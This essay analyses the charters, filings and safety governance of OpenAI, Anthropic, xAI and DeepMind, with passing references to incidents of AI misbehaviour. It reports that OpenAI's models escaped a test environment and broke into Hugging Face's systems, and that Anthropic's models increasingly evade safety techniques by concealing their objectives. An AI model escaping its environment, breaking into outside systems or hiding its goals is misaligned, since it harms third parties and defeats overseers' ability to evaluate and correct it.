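| 2024 | The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", with no mention of safety |

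OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025) covers 2024, although Fortune calls it the 2025 form. Sam Altman signed it on November 17, 2025, three weeks after OpenAI had restructured, so its mission statement may reflect decisions made well after the year it covers.

The removal of "safely" attracted a lot of attention. Bizz Buzz's *From nonprofit idealism to corporate power* presents the changes as an explicit signal that OpenAI ranks profit above product safety. The wording has some legal weight because, as Willison pointed out, the IRS can use it to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. But the nonprofit's binding purpose is in its certificate of incorporation.

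Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, an appeal by critics of the restructuring, had already quoted the purpose in OpenAI's certificate in April 2025 as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The 2024 tax return uses the same words, so OpenAI seems to have brought the return into line with its certificate, which would leave the directors' duties unchanged. The new wording may still reflect how OpenAI's managers want to present the organization.

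The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) paraphrases the mission differently, with the words "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". Because descriptions vary this much, it is worth ordering the full certificate from Delaware before arguing over a single word.

### The charter of OpenAI Group PBC

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary of its nonprofit. By the end of that period, the subsidiary was a limited liability company, and its operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. Delaware does not collect operating agreements, so nobody could order a copy from the state.

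On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalization, in which owners exchanged their interests in the old company for shares in a new one, OpenAI Group PBC. Delaware approved the new company's 30-page charter at 8:07 that morning, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a blog post from a firm that sets up companies. The journalist Garrison Lovely published a copy of the charter in his newsletter, Obsolete, the same day.

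Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites the charter by article, which makes the main clauses easy to find.

- **Mission (Article III).** The company's public benefit is the nonprofit's mission. On "safety and security issues", directors must consider only that mission and may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- **Approval rights (Article IV).** The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N stock, and the company needs its written approval for certain decisions.
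- **Directors (Article V).** Holders of two-thirds of the votes can remove a director, but stockholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

OpenAI's Class N shares give the foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors, as well as a right to remove them. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they carry almost no votes.

The safety clause is stricter than the balancing that Delaware requires by default. Not For Private Gain warned in May 2025 that, without special wording in the charter, the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission. OpenAI added that wording only for safety and security. The group regretted that directors may weigh the mission against stockholders' returns on other subjects, such as lobbying.

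OpenAI's *Our structure*, its public description of the arrangement, is mostly accurate but differs from the charter in emphasis. It says that the foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time, but it overstates the foundation's control by leaving out the other stockholders' power to remove directors. It also understates the directors' duty, because it says the company must advance its mission and consider all stakeholders without mentioning that on safety the directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests.

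Press summaries can also misapply an important word. Obsolete reported that the nonprofit would have "sole authority to appoint and remove" directors, but in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), "sole" applies only to appointments.

The stockholders' removal power would be hard to use against the foundation's wishes. At the recapitalization, the foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share has one vote, reaching two-thirds without the foundation would take about 90% of the remaining votes and would be impossible without Microsoft. The foundation would also choose the replacement for anyone the stockholders removed. Future share sales could make removal without the foundation's support easier by shrinking its stake.

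Under the approval rights quoted in the California memorandum, OpenAI Group needs the foundation's consent to change its mission or governance guidelines, to sell itself or material assets, to issue more Class N stock, to create most other kinds of stock with votes for directors, and to amend its charter or bylaws in ways that particularly harm Class N. These rights last only as long as the foundation holds its Class N stock, and the foundation's board alone decides whether to give up that stock.

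### What the attorneys general required

Anthropic's stockholders are the only people who can sue its directors for neglecting the public benefit. At OpenAI, state officials also have a role because a charity still controls the company. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, reviewed the restructuring for about a year and agreed not to object if OpenAI met a list of conditions.

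Several of them concern the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. It must remain a committee of the nonprofit, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of OpenAI Group, though he can attend its board meetings. OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware does not require of a PBC.

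The foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for OpenAI Group, or a significant reduction in the rights of Class N. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the plan, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears any dispute. The notice requirement does not give the attorney general a veto, so stopping a change would mean persuading the foundation or going to court within a few weeks. Giving up the Class N stock would probably count as a change of control, but the notice requirement should have listed it expressly.

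Critics doubted that the foundation's directors would use their powers, because almost all of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter was the only exception at the time of the recapitalization. A director on both boards has to judge, on the foundation's behalf, decisions they helped make at the company. The conditions require yearly training on these conflicting duties and, within a year, a second director who serves only the foundation.

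OpenAI Group must also have a majority of independent directors, but its own board decides who counts as independent. The newsletter Obsolete counted four of the eight people due to sit on that board as plausibly not independent: Altman and three who ran businesses that were OpenAI customers or could gain from its commercial activity. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, was more optimistic, telling Obsolete that the foundation directors' duty to the mission gave the attorneys general a continuing way to step in.

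Some of OpenAI's most important terms are in private documents, as some of Anthropic's were before its prospectus. A contract between the foundation and the company gives the safety committee its approval right, and a board resolution of September 15, 2024 sets out the committee's authority. California is entitled to a copy of the contract, but OpenAI has published neither document. Outsiders therefore do not know which decisions count as "safety and security".

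At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain (2026) cites this testimony from the trial transcript as evidence that OpenAI had complied with the condition on halting releases.

The same September review rated the directors' duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions as "potentially noncompliant", mainly because OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The clause was still in the charter, but the group doubted whether the directors had followed it, and a copy of the charter cannot show whether they did.

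### Amendments and a prospectus in 2026

Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI Group had not amended its charter since the recapitalization. That is slightly surprising, because new funding normally means an amended charter and the company's valuation had risen. The foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company, and by June 2026 the figure was $852 billion. OpenAI may have sold shares that its charter already authorized, since it had room for 17.87 billion common and 5.52 billion preferred shares. Ordering everything filed in Delaware after October 28, 2025 would show whether the charter has been amended.

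The review also found that two conditions, the first public report on the mission and the appointment of a second director to serve only on the foundation's board, were still unmet. The one-year deadline for appointing the director fell in late October 2026. OpenAI had added two directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put both on the company's board as well as the foundation's.

OpenAI sent a draft prospectus confidentially to the SEC in June, but it may not become public for some time. The company said then that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out while it was private. In November its president, Greg Brockman, expected the company to be ready for a listing in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By December 1 it was aiming for the first half of that year (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising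 Continues*). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which could lead to a charter amendment before any prospectus appears.

Once the prospectus is public, its exhibits should show whether the foundation keeps its Class N rights after the listing. They may also include the safety committee's contract. If they don't, the prospectus should at least show whether the committee's approval right will continue.

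### The three labs compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. Anthropic's row on changing the purpose clause is based on Delaware's default rules, but its final charter may set a higher threshold.

| | OpenAI Group PBC | Anthropic, PBC | X.AI Corp. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | No benefit purpose since May 2024 |
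| Who elects the board | The foundation | The Trust elects four directors and the general vote three | SpaceX, as owner |
| Who can change the clause | The board and stockholders, with the foundation's approval after 21 days' notice to California | The board and a majority of the general vote, which the founders control | SpaceX could add a new one |
| What is public | Charter, agreements with the attorneys general, the nonprofit's tax returns | Charter, Trust Agreement, prospectus with accounts | Nevada filings, SpaceX's SEC filings |

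Of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only OpenAI has to notify a public official before it changes its purpose. Anthropic publishes far more about its finances and has released the contract behind its Trust, while OpenAI's equivalent documents remain private. xAI could drop its purpose without the consent of anyone outside the company. Its official name, X.AI Corp., had never included its benefit corporation status, so the change was not visible in the name.

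A statement that a lab "is a public benefit corporation" therefore needs a date and a supporting document. It is safest to note the date of the latest charter or amendment and check again after a funding round, a merger, a move to another state or a stock market listing, because companies often rewrite their charters at those points. xAI's case shows that regular checks are useful even when nothing seems to have happened. A check in Nevada requires looking at the filing history, while one in Delaware requires paying for any new documents, and a plain copy of a charter as long as OpenAI's costs $68.

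## Judging what the filings say about safety

xAI's filings record the end of its benefit status, and OpenAI's charter requires directors to ignore profit in safety decisions. Neither document shows whether the company ever held back a dangerous model. To get from a filing to a conclusion about safety, a reader has to add evidence that registries don't collect.

### From a filing to a decision

A complete argument needs a recorded fact, evidence that the fact puts pressure on the company, a person who can act on that pressure, and a decision that would otherwise have been different. Commentators often give only the first and last of these. For example, someone might argue that because Google can defer money if Anthropic's revenue falls short, Anthropic will release models too early.

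| Step | In this example | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact | Google may defer part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets | The targets, which Anthropic redacted |
| Pressure | Anthropic needs the money soon enough for a deferral to hurt | Cash, other funding and payments due |
| Person able to act | Someone who approves releases knows about the targets and cares about them | Release procedures, board minutes, bonus terms |
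| Decision | A model comes out earlier, or after less testing, than it otherwise would have | Dated test reports, testimony from staff |

If a reader thinks each of the three moves from one step to the next is 70% likely, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument is about 34% likely (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), even though the filing is genuine. The final step is usually the hardest to establish, because a lab that releases a model just before a funding deadline may simply have finished its tests that week.

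Reassuring arguments have the same gaps. The Trust has a recorded right to elect most of Anthropic's directors, but showing that those directors would stop a release requires more evidence.

### The missing safety budget

DeepMind's accounts don't give a figure for safety spending. In the 2024 strategic report, the directors describe the company's mission as building AI "responsibly", but they give no budget, headcount or share of computing power for safety. The word "safety" does not appear in the strategic report or the directors' report, and the auditor uses it once, in a reference to health and safety law. The cost of any safety researchers is included in the recharges for staff and isn't listed separately.

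The directors report energy use because British law requires large companies to disclose it. They also estimate that business travel and commuting produced 7,300 tonnes of emissions in 2024. No law requires them to report safety spending, so its absence is not evidence that DeepMind neglects safety. A safety spending figure in the strategic report would also have had less assurance than the turnover figure, because Ernst & Young checked that report for consistency with the financial statements but did not cover it in its audit opinion.

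American accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development costs but not to divide them by subject, so Anthropic would have had to volunteer a safety budget in its prospectus. The press would probably have reported such a figure, and none seems to have surfaced. The surest check is to search the full prospectus for "safety", "alignment" and "interpretability" and look for amounts of money, staff numbers or shares of computing power near those words.

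Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests why a separate safety budget might be hard to produce. The company keeps safety research in-house because it considers the work valuable to the public and to the business. That is plausible, since a method for stopping a model from deceiving its users reduces risk and also makes the product better. But any figure would then depend on how the lab defined safety research. If a lab had 200 researchers, with 50 working only on safety and 100 on methods that make models both safer and more useful, it could truthfully report that either 25% or 75% of them did safety work.

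The same announcement describes the Public Benefit Fund, a company that Anthropic wholly owns. At the offer price, the fund's Anthropic shares were worth about $70 billion, and the board can add another 2% of Anthropic's shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. The fund is not a safety budget, and Anthropic's main example of a use for the money is helping workers who lose out because of AI.

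Promises about computing power are just as hard to check. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Its registry filings would not have shown whether the team received its share.

### What Anthropic told investors about risk

Anthropic's risk factors, the part of the prospectus that describes what could harm the investment, take up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. The company also warns that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, could do harm at scale without human involvement, and that the whole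 insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

The SEC asks companies to disclose the main factors that make an investment risky. Investors who lose money can sue if a prospectus leaves out something important, and a clear warning makes such a lawsuit harder to win. An extra warning does a company little harm, so its lawyers have good reason to include remote risks along with likely ones.

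The State of AI, a website about the industry, nevertheless considers these warnings more meaningful than Anthropic's earlier ones. It argues that talking about existential risk used to be good marketing for Anthropic, but that investors can hold managers liable for what they state in a prospectus. That liability is a good reason to trust the statements of fact, but a much weaker reason to read anything into a sentence about what "could" happen, because hardly anyone could prove such a sentence false.

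The risk factors are therefore most useful where they describe the present. Anthropic's models already write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. They have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives. Anthropic concludes that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result".

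A company that presents an existing problem as a mere possibility risks being sued by investors. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue such a claim against Alphabet, which had repeated general security warnings without mentioning a flaw it had already found in its Google+ social network.

Readers have disagreed about whether Anthropic's warnings are extreme or mild. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) called them some of the most extreme in the history of stock market listings. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Mills was comparing the prospectus with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between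 10% and 25%, a far stronger statement than saying that it "could".

Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic had understated how much it was willing to sacrifice for safety. If it did, it may have been trying to reassure investors, so the understatement is poor evidence of how it would act. The alarming passages are equally poor evidence of its intentions, since its lawyers had reason to include them whatever managers believed.

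The length of a company's risk disclosures is an even worse guide. Mills puts Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. DeepMind's directors describe their company's main risks in fewer than 160 words, covering competition, changing laws and the possible failure of sister companies to keep talented staff. They don't mention harm from AI itself. DeepMind Technologies has a single shareholder, which already knows its business and won't sue it over a missing warning.

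Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus contains little about the risks to people other than investors, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The rules explain much of the omission, because harm to outsiders belongs in the risk factors only if it could also hurt the investment. The insurance warning, for example, is about losses that Anthropic might have to bear, although the victims would bear them if the company couldn't pay.

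### Profit, politics and cautious wording

Anthropic tells investors on the cover of the prospectus that it must balance their financial interests against the public benefit. Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing has a part headed "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits". Axios had suggested in June that the balancing requirement could lead some investors to value the stock less. A warning about lower returns makes it harder for stockholders to complain later if the company gives up revenue for safety, but it does not commit the company to doing so.

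The wording of Anthropic's promises adds to the leeway that experts described to ABC News. The company writes only that it will "strive" to bring humanity safely through the arrival of transformative AI. It created the Trust to "help ensure" responsible balancing, and the Trust is "intended" to be independent. Anthropic could fail at all of this without having said anything false. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, and that motto was never legally binding either.

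The political risks are more concrete. Anthropic warned that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). An Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) read this as referring to the Trump administration and said Anthropic had no plans to change its behavior.

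Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the dispute could drive away customers however the courts ruled. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept serious harm to its business for its principles. But that evidence comes from public events, and the prospectus mainly adds an account of the possible damage.

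### The Public Benefit Report

The first of the five goals in Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", which Anthropic explains as being able to develop and deploy powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm. The second is for every AI developer to follow safe practices, backed by law. Six of the twelve pages of assessment cover these two goals, and the rest cover democracy, prosperity and the sharing of AI's benefits.

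In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith", and promises "concrete proof". Her first examples are mostly useful things people have done with Claude. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces a report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day, and security researchers have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws. Finding those flaws makes the world safer, but none of these examples involves Anthropic delaying a model or turning down a sale.

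The goals also describe the state of the world, which Anthropic only partly controls, as Amodei acknowledges. "Solved" has no obvious unit of measurement. A reader could learn more from a yearly count of releases that Anthropic postponed for safety reasons, or the share of its research computing that went to alignment.

The report is more informative when read alongside the prospectus. To show progress on its first goal, Anthropic has to measure whether its models are aligned, and it told investors that its ability to do so may decline. If it does, finding fewer problems could mean either that the models have improved or that they have become better at hiding problems. A future report that counts fewer failures should therefore also explain how well the tests can detect them.

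The Trust's closing commentary starts on page 17 and runs about two pages. Because the company publishes it, praise from the trustees would prove little. It would mean much more if they disagreed with one of the company's assessments or named a decision they had changed, so readers can check each year's edition for either.

### Whether Alphabet's money made DeepMind freer

DeepMind's losses before 2020 can be read as a hopeful sign for safety. Alphabet paid for years of research that had no outside customers, then waived the loans, so no lender could demand quick results. A lab in that position can spend a year on a safety problem that nobody would pay it to solve.

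But a lab with only one funder has to keep that funder satisfied. Its owner's subsidy freed DeepMind from the pressure to please many customers but left it dependent on that owner, which refused the founders' request for more independence.

The events of 2023 favor the second interpretation. Alphabet companies paid for DeepMind's research through service fees both before and after Google combined DeepMind's teams with Google Brain. DeepMind's directors said the change was meant to "accelerate progress" in AI. Google could therefore set the lab's pace without changing how it paid for the research.

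Alphabet's control over DeepMind could make the lab more cautious or less. If Alphabet wanted slower releases, DeepMind might slow down more readily than an independent company with impatient investors. To judge which is true, a reader would need to know who at Google approves releases and whether that person has ever overruled the lab's safety staff. The two directors of DeepMind Technologies probably don't approve releases.

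### Whether revenue targets hasten releases

New models bring in customers, so a company that needs to reach a revenue target has a reason to release them sooner. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing by the company's standards. As he reads the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI. The State of AI reports that Coxon, who joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

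Google's targets are unlikely to cause a rushed release because the amounts involved are small relative to Anthropic's funds. The $10 billion of Google's promised funding that remained after the listing equaled about 4% of Anthropic's June cash and securities plus its expected November proceeds. If delaying a model for three months cost Anthropic a tenth of its third-quarter revenue, it would lose $1.7 billion, less than 1% of the same total.

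Fixed commitments are a more plausible source of pressure. The roughly $70.7 billion due in the year after September comes to $17.7 billion a quarter, more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The company has to pay for most of the computers whether or not it has a new model to run on them. It could afford to delay one release, but it could not keep delaying releases for several years without raising more money.

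A revenue target can also encourage caution, since a serious accident would drive away the business customers who provide the revenue. This argument is strongest for failures that customers would notice quickly, and much weaker for harm that falls on outsiders or takes years to appear.

Anthropic has delayed at least one important model, Mythos, and Dario Amodei counts this among the decisions that hurt the company commercially. Funding terms could still affect when Anthropic releases models, but anyone who argues that they do has to explain why the effect was too weak to prevent this delay, and separate it from the effect of competition, which would push Anthropic to release models even if Google had attached no conditions.

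### Whether the Trust restrains management

In its announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) calls the Trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The argument for this description is that the Trust controls most board seats. Managers who know that the Trust's directors could dismiss the chief executive may drop a risky plan before anyone votes on it, so the Trust could have influence without using its powers.

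Others think the structure only permits restraint. The directors of a public benefit corporation may put safety ahead of profit, but the balancing duty does not specify how often they must. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed with Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard Law School professor, what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

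Tallarita's earlier research gives some reason for doubt. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, which he wrote with Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in states that let directors consider employees and other groups. Directors and executives had negotiated gains for shareholders and themselves but very little protection for anyone else, so permission alone had hardly changed their behavior.

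However, those companies had no equivalent of the Trust. Their stockholders stood to profit from the sale and elected the directors who negotiated it, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake. The study is therefore better evidence about benefit status than about the Trust.

Mowshowitz has a different doubt: the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its trustees might notice a conflict of interest or a badly run board but miss a technical problem that the company's own researchers had underestimated. They could make up for this by hiring independent experts or choosing directors who understand AI safety, so it matters whether the Trust Agreement gives them a budget and a right to information.

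The best evidence would be a decision changed by the trustees or their directors, but documented cases are hard to find. The Bernanke announcement gives no example. Anthropic announces new trustees, but the trustees' advice to the board and management usually stays private.

Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of rules on dangerous capabilities, would be a good place to look for the Trust's influence. Early versions required the board to consult the Trust before making changes. The third version dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Outsiders can't tell from the new policy whether the trustees agreed with this, objected without success, or had little to do with it.

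In a better-documented example, OpenAI's safety committee twice asked to delay a model, but even these requests became public at a trial, not in a filing.

### Judging the labs by their conduct

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought were hard to reconcile with its concern about safety. They included the weaker scaling policy, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Dario Amodei's reply.

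Amodei replied that Anthropic had sacrificed far more than Calvin's list suggested. Besides the delay of Mythos and the Pentagon dispute, he cited its support for California's SB 53, its strict safeguards against biological weapons, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. He accepted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes but defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary flexibility. More broadly, he argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier.

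Mowshowitz agreed that many of these decisions were costly, though he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. The cost matters because a company that cared only about appearances would be less likely to pay it. But much of the information about the costs comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't easily tell how much revenue a delay or a safeguard lost.

The exchange also weakens the idea that legal form explains conduct. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation with a Trust when it made the decisions on both lists. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but according to Mowshowitz it was dropping its support for export controls while Anthropic continued to support them. A founder-led company with an ordinary charter could have made every decision on Amodei's list, as long as its investors didn't object.

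People with access to Anthropic provide some useful evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Employees can also anonymously report suspected breaches of the company's scaling policy, although outsiders don't normally see those reports.

Delaware law also lets stockholders inspect board minutes for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Since the listing, anyone can become a stockholder by buying a Class A share. The minutes could show whether the Trust's directors questioned a release and how they voted. But the stockholder would have to justify the request, and Anthropic could require them to keep what they read confidential.
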